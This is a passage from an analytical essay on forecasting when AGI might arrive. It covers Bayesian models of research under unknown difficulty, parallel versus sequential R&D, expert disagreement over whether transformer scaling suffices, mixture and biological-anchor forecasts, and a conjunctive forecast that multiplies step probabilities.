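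A count of failed years can't show whether the approach is wrong or the task is harder than expected. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents a model that tracks both possibilities. AGI is one of its examples, since a computer scientist may not know which architecture to use or at what scale general intelligence would appear.

### Updating on the approach and the problem together

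In Wu's model, a project can think up a new approach at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others, and nobody can see which ones are valid. The problem is hard with probability δ and easy otherwise. Work on a valid approach brings success at a constant rate, λ₁ a year if the problem is easy and a lower λ₂ if it is hard. The effort a valid approach needs is therefore random, averaging 1/λ₁ years for an easy problem and 1/λ₂ years for a hard one.

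Now suppose the project has worked on one approach for K years without success. If the approach is flawed, this was certain to happen. If it is valid and the problem is easy, the chance of so long a failure was e^(−λ₁K). The overall chance of seeing no success by now was:

A = 1 − ν + ν × e^(−λ₁K) if the problem is easy

B = 1 − ν + ν × e^(−λ₂K) if the problem is hard

Bayes' rule then gives both posteriors:

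P(hard, given no success) = δB / ((1 − δ)A + δB)

P(valid, given no success) = ν × ((1 − δ)e^(−λ₁K) + δe^(−λ₂K)) / ((1 − δ)A + δB)

Take an observer who gives the approach a 30% chance of being valid and the problem a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year on an easy problem and 0.05 a year on a hard one, so the average wait is two years or twenty. After five years without success, A is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.082, or 0.725, and B is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.779, or 0.934. The posteriors are:

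P(hard, given no success) = (0.5 × 0.934) / (0.5 × 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.934) ≈ 56%

P(valid, given no success) = 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.082 + 0.5 × 0.779) / 0.829 ≈ 16%

Belief in the approach would have fallen to 3% if the observer had known that the problem was easy, but only to 25% if they had known it was hard, because hard problems take twenty years on average and only five had passed. Failure is therefore weaker evidence against the approach when the difficulty is uncertain than when the problem is known to be easy.

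That protection hardly extends to the near-term forecast. About nine-tenths of the remaining probability that the approach is valid lies in the case where the problem is hard and success is slow. So although the chance that the approach is valid has roughly halved, the chance that it succeeds in the next year has fallen by a factor of five.

| Years on the approach without success | Chance that it is valid | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that it succeeds in the next year |
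|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 16% | 56% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 56% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 7% | 54% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 3% | 51% | 0.1% |

The observer's belief that the problem is hard rises for about five years and then drifts back towards 50%. After 40 years, the observer is nearly sure that the approach is flawed. A flawed approach would fail on an easy problem too, so its failure is not evidence about how hard the problem is.

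The result also depends on how much the observer initially trusted the approach. Someone who started at 60% instead of 30% would, after the same five years, still give the approach a 39% chance of being valid and put the chance that the problem is hard at 66%. Someone who had been certain of the approach could not attribute the failure to it, and would put the chance that the problem is hard at 90%. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about why the same project failed, which partly explains why the dispute over present AI architectures continues.

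### Why abandoned approaches come back

Wu's main theorem is that if the project knows how hard the problem is, it should work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good and start another. If it doesn't know, its best plan is to alternate between new approaches and old ones.

The first half holds because the approaches are independent. When the project drops its first approach, it has decided that a new one is worth the cost of starting. Years of failure on the second approach don't change its estimate of the first or make a third look any worse than the second did. The project therefore faces the same choice as before and again chooses a new approach.

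When the difficulty is unknown, failure on the second approach is also news about the problem, and so about every other approach. Take the numbers above, and suppose that the project discounts the future by 5% a year and that each new approach costs 5% of what success is worth. Wu's condition for the best plan then gives about 3.9 years on the first approach, followed by 3.9 on the second. During those second 3.9 years, several beliefs shift:

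| | When the project drops the first approach | After equal time on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 56% | 62% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 17% | 18% |
| Hazard rate on the first approach | 2.0% a year | 1.9% a year |
| Hazard rate on a fresh approach | 7.4% a year | 6.6% a year |

The first approach now seems slightly more likely to be valid, although nobody has worked on it since, because the project attributes more of that approach's early failure to the difficulty of the problem. A new approach still has a better chance of succeeding in the next year, but starting one takes resources, and for a while its advantage is too small to justify them. The project therefore divides its time between the two old approaches for about ten months, until each has had 4.3 years, and then starts a third. After giving the third approach the same 4.3 years,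 it divides its time among all three until each has had about 4.9 years.

As the project becomes more convinced that the problem is hard, it gives each approach more time. That time always stays between what would be best for a problem known to be easy, here about 2.7 years, and what would be best for one known to be hard, about 21 years.

Wu also finds that the project should never stop trying new approaches if a hard problem is still solvable. Long failure on the existing approaches eventually suggests that all of them were flawed, and the problem then looks about as promising as it did at the start. If "hard" means impossible, the project should try only a limited number of approaches. After that, it can keep working on those it has, which costs nothing extra in the model, but starting another is not worth the cost.

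### Reading a change of direction

An outside observer who already knew about the years of failure learns little when a developer announces that it has dropped an approach. In the example, the abandoned approach still has a 17% chance of being valid. But an observer who had expected the developer to keep using it should now expect success sooner, because a fresh approach has a 6% chance of succeeding in the next year, compared with 1.7% for the old one.

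We can learn more from how long the developer stayed with its approach. Wu shows that, in the model with known difficulty, the optimal time to spend on an approach is longer when valid approaches work slowly or new ones cost more. A developer that stays with one architecture for a decade therefore probably expects slow progress or finds the alternatives expensive. It may also have poor incentives, since in Wu's model founders who share the proceeds with an investor stay with each approach too long.

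In the model, a developer returns to an idea it dropped years ago because everything else has failed too, not because the idea has started to work. By then the estimated difficulty is higher and the old idea's own hazard rate is slightly lower, so an observer who sees the return should move the expected date of success later.

Still, a developer may return to an old approach for other reasons. Wu notes that if the approaches were never equally promising, a developer may go back to an old one even when it knows how difficult the task is, because the untried ones look worse and worse. Carnehl and Schneider (2023), whom Wu cites, find that a deadline can lead to the same behaviour. A developer may also have found something new, such as a fix for whatever stopped it the first time. I think an observer would need some detail about the reasons before moving a forecast far in either direction.

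An abandoned approach may still be workable, as the atomic bomb project shows. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) recounts that the United States began with five methods of producing the material for a bomb, and that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites, but it proved intractable, and the government cancelled the plant in November 1942. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking a bomb. An observer in 1943 could rightly have expected nothing from centrifuges before the end of the war, but should not have concluded that they couldn't work.

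A developer's persistence is also hard to interpret when its results are private. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses a game in which players see each other's choices but not each other's outcomes. Players may experiment more than is efficient, partly because continuing induces the other player to experiment in future. A developer that keeps investing may have seen promising results, but it may also have other reasons to be seen investing.

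### Learning from other developers' failures

Wu's model has a single decision-maker, but it grew out of work on strategic experimentation, which involves several. Economists usually describe this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with a safe arm that pays a known amount and a risky arm that may pay more or nothing. In *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), each player can learn from the others' attempts. Each player therefore has a reason to leave the experimenting to others, but also a reason to experiment more now, because this can lead the others to run their future experiments sooner, and the player will learn from those.

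*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) simplifies the mathematics by assuming that the risky arm is either good for every player or bad for every player, and that a good arm produces breakthroughs at random times. Until the first breakthrough, the players' belief that the arm is good falls at a rate proportional to their total effort. Suppose an approach to AI works for every developer or for none, and the problem is known to be easy. One developer's five years of failure then lower belief in the approach from 30% to 3%, as in the example above, and five developers working at the same pace would produce the same fall in one year. An observer of a single project should therefore also count its rivals' years on the same approach.

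Keller and colleagues found that in the symmetric equilibrium of this game, where all players behave alike, the players give up at the same level of pessimism as a lone player would, although they would gain as a group from continuing longer. Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect disappears because only a breakthrough can make the others more willing to experiment, and after a breakthrough there is nothing left to learn. Developers racing to AGI probably have less reason to leave the experimenting to others than these players do, because the players lose nothing when someone else succeeds first.

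The drug industry offers some evidence on how companies interpret a rival's failure. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drug development from 1997 to 2014, focusing on phase II trials, which are typically the first major test of whether a drug works. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project when a rival dropped a drug that used the same technology and targeted the same disease market. A failure with the same technology in a different market raised the termination rate by 18%. A failure in the same market with a different technology had no effect on average.

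So companies seem to blame the approach, or the combination of approach and disease, much more than the disease itself. But a rival's exit also leaves more of the market for everyone else, so bad news about the difficulty and good news about competition could cancel out and produce the same zero effect. Krieger found that companies became less likely to quit after such failures when there was little competition, which suggests the market effect was real. The study also measures what companies did after the news, not whether they drew the right conclusion.

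### Several approaches at once

A project that can't tell which approach is valid can also try several at once. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued for this in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He thought parallel work made most sense when the advance sought was large, when nobody knew which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

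Scherer works through a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good and needing another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of needing another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once lowers the expected total to $88 million and about 51 months. A third shortens the project further but raises the expected cost.

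Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel work only with a single attempt. The Air Force could also test one design, drop it if it was bad and then test another. Testing up to three designs in turn has an expected cost of only $80.4 million but takes almost 66 months on average. Parallel work mainly saves time, so observers should expect more of it from developers who believe that being early is worth a lot.

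For W independent approaches that each have a chance P of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^W. In the running example, P is 17% for five years of work. If five teams each took a different approach, the formula would give 61%. But the approaches share a problem, and if it is hard for one team it is hard for all of them. The correct calculation works out the chance separately for an easy and a hard problem and then averages the two:

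| Approaches, each with its own team for five years | If the teams' failures were independent | Allowing for shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 55% |
| 10 | 85% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | 87% |

With twenty teams, the correct chance of failure is 13%, about five times what the simple formula gives. Almost all of that 13% comes from the case where the problem is hard. If "hard" meant impossible, no number of teams could raise the chance of success above 50%.

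These figures assume that each extra approach has its own staff. A single team that splits five years equally among five approaches would have a 27% chance, ignoring the time needed to start each one. That is still higher than the 17% chance from spending all five years on one approach.

The economists Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) used the same reasoning for COVID-19 vaccines in *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic*, splitting each candidate's chance of success into four parts. As of August 2020, they estimated a 90% chance that a vaccine against the virus was possible at all. They multiplied this by the chance that the type of vaccine would work (80% for established types and 60% for RNA vaccines), an 80% chance that the subtype would work, and a 50% chance that a candidate already in the last phase of trials would succeed. A late-stage candidate of an established type therefore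 had a 29% chance of success.

By their estimates, three such candidates of the same subtype would have had a 50% chance of producing at least one success, while three from different established types would have had a 62% chance, close to the 64% expected if they were fully independent. The chance of at least one success could never exceed 90%, however many candidates a government bought. A similar estimate for AI would depend on how much the competing approaches have in common, which can't be determined by counting developers.

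### What the model leaves out

Real approaches often fail for the same specific reason, whereas Wu treats them as independent apart from the difficulty they share. In *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design*, Cazenave (2026) ran a hundred computer searches at once for RNA molecules that fold into a given shape. The formula for independent searches fit the results well on easy puzzles but badly on hard ones, because the searches kept arriving at the same partial designs and getting stuck on the same faults. Letting the searches share their best results worked better. On one hard puzzle, searches that shared results took 28 minutes to reach a stage that took independent searches five hours. But the shared designs became nearly identical, so Cazenave added rules to keep a variety of faults among them.

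Rival research teams have a reason to converge on the same approaches. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that the possible ways of attacking a problem are often public knowledge. Ten developers may therefore be trying only two or three approaches.

One project's failure can also improve the odds for others. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) studies a set of research projects of which only one can lead to the breakthrough. If exactly one of five equally promising approaches works, ruling out the first raises each of the others from 20% to 25%. In Wu's model, by contrast, a failure leaves the chance that a fresh approach is valid at 30% but suggests that success with it would take longer. An observer has to decide which model fits before treating one developer's failure as good or bad news for another.

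The model also assumes that a project has either solved the problem or has nothing to show. But AI developers produce intermediate results, and these can outweigh the evidence from years without success. Suppose that after the five years the project achieves something that a valid approach had a 60% chance of producing by then and a flawed one only 20%. The probability that the approach is valid rises from 16% to 36%, higher than where it started. The 20% is the hard number to estimate, because flawed approaches can make real progress before they stall.

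Scale thresholds are a more serious omission for AI. In the model, a valid approach has the same chance of success in its first month as in its fiftieth. In Wu's more general version, approaches can work at different speeds, but the chance of success per unit of effort on a given approach still never rises as the work goes on. In practice it could rise, if an architecture becomes generally intelligent only above a certain size. If everyone knew that a valid approach needed at least ten years of effort, five years of failure would leave their belief that the approach is valid at 30%.

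When the threshold is unknown, the chance of success on the next try can rise after repeated failures while the chance of ever succeeding falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this pattern. Suppose an approach again has a 30% chance of being valid and, if valid, is equally likely to start working in any of its first ten years. After five years without success, the chance that it is valid is 18%, much as in Wu's model. But the chance of success in the next year has risen from 3% to 3.5%, while in Wu's model it fell from 6.6% to 1.3%.

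Thresholds also weaken the case for spreading effort. A team that gives five approaches a year each may leave all of them too small to work, and would then learn nothing about which are valid.

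## Whether current architectures are enough

Almost all frontier developers are scaling up versions of the same approach, so if it is flawed, they will all fail unless one of them switches. Experts disagree about whether it is flawed, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each side.

### What developers do now

Current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the developer keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

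Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and they add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks as an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts all of this, including the agent software, as the current paradigm.

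Critics say the recipe leaves out several human abilities, including continual learning. A released model's weights no longer change, so it doesn't retain what it learns from its context window (the text it is working with). It also learns inefficiently, needing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may also lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let it predict the results of an action.

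Current models are also uneven. In Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis says that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary maths wrong if someone phrases the question in a certain way. He also says that models can plan over short periods but can't plan over long ones the way people can.

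### The case that present methods suffice

The most prominent defender of this view is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Patel interviewed for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in February 2026. Amodei has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal the model can keep getting better at. He said that pretraining was still producing gains and that RL had begun to do the same. On maths contests and many other tasks, performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time improves performance by about the same amount.

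Amodei also thinks RL will develop as pretraining did. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a numerical pattern. RL started with maths contests and code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise in a similar way.

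He said that models may not need continual learning. A context window of a million tokens holds what a person would take days or weeks to read, and models learn well from what is in it. He said that this, together with the skills from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

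Patel objected that context windows had hardly grown for about two years and that users found models got worse when the windows were very full. He also said he hired people for simple text tasks that a model could do moderately well, because the people improved with feedback over the months and the model didn't. Amodei regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem and pointed out that coding agents kept improving without on-the-job learning. But a programmer's past decisions are mostly recorded in the code, while much of what a video editor learns about a client isn't written down.

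Amodei was 90% confident that AI would reach what he calls a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. New methods could be invented within those ten years, so his forecast doesn't imply that he was 95% sure present methods suffice.

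### The case for one or two more ideas

Hassabis takes a middle position. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He was sure that today's large models would be at least a key component of the final system, and possibly all of it.

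Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise much worse than people do and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human.

The best argument for the middle position is that it fits both the successes and the gaps of current models. Models that prove famous theorems have plainly learned something general, but unlike a person who could do that, they forget everything at the end of the day. The position is also hard to refute, since a supporter can describe almost any advance as one of the missing ideas.

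Of the people discussed here, Hassabis changed his forecast most visibly during 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts his January estimate that AGI was five to ten years away with his statement at Stanford a few months later that he expected it in 2030, give or take a year. In October he said two to three years, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Between January and October, his earliest date moved from 2031 to 2028.

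Hassabis doesn't seem to have decided that scaling is enough, however. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. The simplest reading is that he still expects to need new ideas but thinks they will come sooner.

### The case for a different architecture

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. Before leaving, he told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Digital Journal, that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he raised $1.03 billion for AMI, the company he then founded to build AI around world models.

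LeCun's view hadn't changed by the end of 2026. He supports it with a calculation that 杨 (2026) reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* for the Chinese site DoNews. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all public text on the internet and comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

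16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much raw data through sight alone as a large language model has through text. LeCun concludes that training on text can never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

I find this argument weaker than it looks. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, since one second of a view is nearly the same as the next, and people who are blind from birth still develop human intelligence. Developers also train models on images and video. The calculation even helps Amodei with what he admits is a puzzle, that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer. If raw sensory data counts, a child learns from at least as much data as a model, but of a different kind.

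LeCun's comparison with driving is harder to answer. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks next-word prediction works well for code and mathematics because they consist of predictable sequences, but most real-world information is much less predictable.

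Another objection to the current learning method is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of computing and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Patel attributed this objection to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, but warned that Sutton might not put it this way. Amodei cites Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which favours general methods that exploit computing power, as support for scaling. Sutton and Amodei both value computing power but disagree about which learning method to use it for.

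The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AGI will need to combine insights from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) with something else. In mid-2026 he still ruled out AGI this decade and endorsed the reasons Hassabis had given in January. Hassabis had required AGI to be able to invent a theory like general relativity or a new style of art, and to match human physical skill. Marcus's disagreement with the optimists may therefore be partly about the definition of AGI.

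### Asking researchers

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses in total. About 67% of respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% figure may come from a fairly small, self-selected group.

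The wording doesn't justify news reports that took the result as support for LeCun. Hassabis now expects AGI within three years, but he could also have answered "unlikely" because he leans towards thinking that scaling won't be enough. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises the panel's list of gaps, which includes long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. Someone could accept all of these gaps and agree with either LeCun or Hassabis.

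Although 76% of the researchers answered "unlikely", the average chance they all gave scaling could be above or below 24%. If those who answered "unlikely" meant 5% on average and the rest meant 60%, the overall average would be 18%. If those who answered "unlikely" meant 25% and the rest still meant 60%, it would be 33%.

The survey's answers are also old for this field. For example, 62% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind programmers write. The proofs that language models produced in 2026 make half look too high, at least for mathematics. No later survey appears to have asked the same question about scaling, so nobody knows how many of these researchers have changed their minds.

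### Turning the dispute into a forecast

A forecaster who can't settle the dispute can weight each side's forecast by the chance that it is right, as with a possible slowdown. The result is called a mixture:

P(AGI by a date) = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the probability that present methods suffice, a is the chance of AGI by the date if they do, and b is the chance if they don't. If a is 70%, b is 10% and w is 0.6, the overall chance of AGI by the date is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%. Lowering w to 0.3 reduces it to 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10%, or 28%.

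Two people who disagree strongly about the technology can therefore make forecasts only 18 points apart. The gap shrinks further if they think a replacement could come quickly. With b at 30%, the forecasts are 54% and 42%.

The middle position is easier to represent as a branch of its own. The table uses illustrative chances of AGI by the end of 2031, and gives each of three observers different weights:

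| Observer | Present methods suffice (70% by 2031) | One or two more ideas (40%) | Different architecture (10%) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of scaling | 60% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Middle position | 30% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| Critic | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

If Hassabis still expects to need new ideas but thinks they will come sooner, he has raised the 40% figure without changing the weights. Raising that figure to 60% would increase the middle observer's forecast from 43% to 53%.

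The weight given to present methods also depends on the milestone. LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, so someone who shares his view could still expect an Automated Coder soon. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder case because it also needs research taste. An observer might reasonably give present methods a weight of 90% for the first milestone, 70% for the second and 40% for an AGI that has to learn physical tasks as quickly as a teenager.

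A forecast for a single project should use values of a and b specific to its developer. The value of b should be higher for a developer with a large research staff working on alternatives, as Hassabis says DeepMind has, than for one that puts everything into scaling.

### How long a new idea would take

The hardest number to estimate is b. *From AGI to ASI* calls forecasts beyond a change of paradigm "quite vacuous", because nobody knows what the new method will be or how much computing power, energy and data it will need.

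*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the chance of a major new idea from the time since the last comparable one. It uses the same Pareto distribution as Fallenstein and Mennen, with α = 1. If the last such idea came t years ago, the chance of another within s years is s/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important idea has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

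The result depends heavily on how large the missing idea is. If AGI needs only one more idea as large as long written reasoning, which the post lists as a landmark from 2024, the same formula gives a 71% chance that someone finds it within five years. The chance is 36% for an idea as large as the transformer and 24% for one as large as deep learning.

These are the chances of an invention, and AGI would come some time after it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. The post argues that the next delay would be shorter, because most of those years were spent scaling up, and developers now have the computers to do that. *From AGI to ASI* is less optimistic, because a new method's advantages may appear only at large scale, and reaching that scale could take a lot of investment and engineering on systems designed for other methods.

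*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a stronger claim that critics sometimes make. They argue that present systems can neither become AGI nor invent their own successor, because that invention takes a kind of creative leap these systems can't make. If so, b depends on human researchers alone. If AI can instead do much of the search for a new architecture, b could be nearly as high as a, and whether current architectures are enough would make little difference to when AGI arrives.

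### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known mixture forecast for AI. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Sarma and colleagues count it among the models that shape expectations about AI in research, industry and government.

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She took six possible answers from biology and gave each a weight:

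| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| About as much as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Enough to train a network of roughly the brain's power on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Enough to train a network that holds about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
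| About as much as all animal nervous systems performed over evolution | 10% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

The time until feedback matters because training on the same number of attempts takes vastly more computation when each result takes a year to arrive. For each hypothesis, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the training, assuming that chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. The weighted average of these estimates gave a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance that the training would be affordable by 2036.

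In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and her probability of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. One reason was that training with quick feedback now seemed more likely to be enough, so she gave more weight to one of the hypotheses that need less compute. Part of the change also came from her picturing a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI.

Cotra's mixture mostly represents uncertainty about difficulty. Six of its seven rows assume that methods like those of 2020 would work with enough computation, and only the last allows for LeCun's view. To give that view 40%, a forecaster would have to cut the other six weights by a third. The model is more useful for estimating a, the chance of success if the approach is valid, than for estimating w.

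### What should move the weight

Results that both sides expected shouldn't change the weight given to either side, and much of what makes the news is of this kind. Sarma and colleagues point out that both sides expect more computing power to keep improving benchmark scores. LeCun's view is also compatible with great success in mathematics, so the Riemann proof should barely change the opinion of someone who already understood his view that way. It should have more effect on someone who thought advanced reasoning needed symbolic techniques.

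Tasks unlike those the developer trained the model on would provide more informative evidence. The RAND review suggests watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether they improve reasoning on unfamiliar problems, about cause and effect, and over many steps. If a much larger run improved performance only on tasks covered in training, an observer should lower w. Broad gains on subjects with no automatic grader would raise w, because Amodei is least sure about those tasks.

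Training data offers another test. The review cites an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. If models then keep improving at the same pace by learning from AI-generated data or from their own attempts at tasks, critics will have lost one of their arguments. A slowdown would be ambiguous, because money or chips might have run short at the same time.

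Robots would be a good test of LeCun's argument. If a robot built around a present-day model could learn an unfamiliar household job after a few hours of practice, that would be strong evidence against his view. If a robot using AMI's world models did so first, that would mainly raise b, because it would show that an alternative exists but not that transformers can't do the same.

Developers' and founders' claims about their own approaches deserve less weight. Amodei needs investors to believe in scaling, and LeCun has raised a billion dollars on the claim that it won't work. A statement against the speaker's interest would be stronger evidence, for example if Anthropic announced that it needed a new architecture.

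The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as a present method. Long written reasoning was a new idea in 2024 and is now standard. Someone who said in 2022 that pretraining alone would never be enough may have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that progress would stop. One workable definition is a transformer that developers pretrain, improve with RL and release with fixed weights. Continual learning would then count as evidence for present methods if it came from longer context windows, and for the middle position if it required a model that keeps changing its own weights. Amodei's "year or two" for solving continual learning ends in February 2028. If models still can't learn a job over several months by then, the forecaster should lower both w and the chance of AGI in the middle branch.

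## Adding up several unsolved subproblems

Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and the AAAI panel listed more gaps than that. Continual learning, long-term planning and reliable perception may each be a separate subproblem that a project has to solve before it succeeds. Even if a forecaster has a good estimate for each subproblem, the overall forecast depends heavily on how they combine the estimates.

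### Series and parallel

Suppose a project has three subproblems left, each with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait for each is then two years, and the chance of solving a given one within three years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

If each subproblem has its own team, the teams can work in parallel, and the project succeeds when the slowest of them does:

P(all three within three years, in parallel) = 0.777³ ≈ 47%

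If work on each subproblem can start only after the previous one is finished, the waits add up. On average, 1.5 successes would come in three years. To find the chance of at least three, we subtract the chances of none, one and two:

P(all three within three years, in series) = 1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 19%

The expected time in series is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6 years. In parallel, the first success takes two-thirds of a year on average because three teams are working at once. The second takes another year and the third another two, for a total of about 3.7 years. More than half of that time is spent on the last subproblem, so an observer who sees two of the three solved quickly shouldn't expect the third to follow at the same pace.

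The gap widens as the list grows. Ten such subproblems would take 5.9 years on average in parallel and 20 in series.

But working in parallel takes three times the staff. If a single team divides its time among the three subproblems, and a third of the effort means a third of the hazard rate, the expected time is 6 years again. Most real projects mix parallel and sequential work. A developer can work on perception and memory at the same time, but it can't test whether a model sticks to a year-long plan until the model can remember what it did months earlier.

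### Ten steps to 0.4%

Many forecasters leave out the waiting times and estimate only the probability that each step will happen by a deadline. They then multiply these probabilities to get a conjunctive forecast, in which every step has to succeed.

The main example for AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics.

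Their target is demanding. Transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost, which they set at $25 an hour. It also has to be in use on a large scale. Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knew how, but progress was promising |
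| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Costs had to fall about 100,000-fold |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and builds them in large numbers | 60% | Robots still failed at basic tasks after decades of work |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | AGI might need anything from 100,000 to a billion silicon wafers |
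| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Threats to jobs and security would push governments to act |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early, expensive AGI might advise slowing down |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could shut down most AI chip production |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics would become more likely |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | A depression had a 10% chance of happening and, if it did, a 50% chance of causing too long a delay |

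The product is 0.4%. The first five steps alone bring the forecast down to about 1%.

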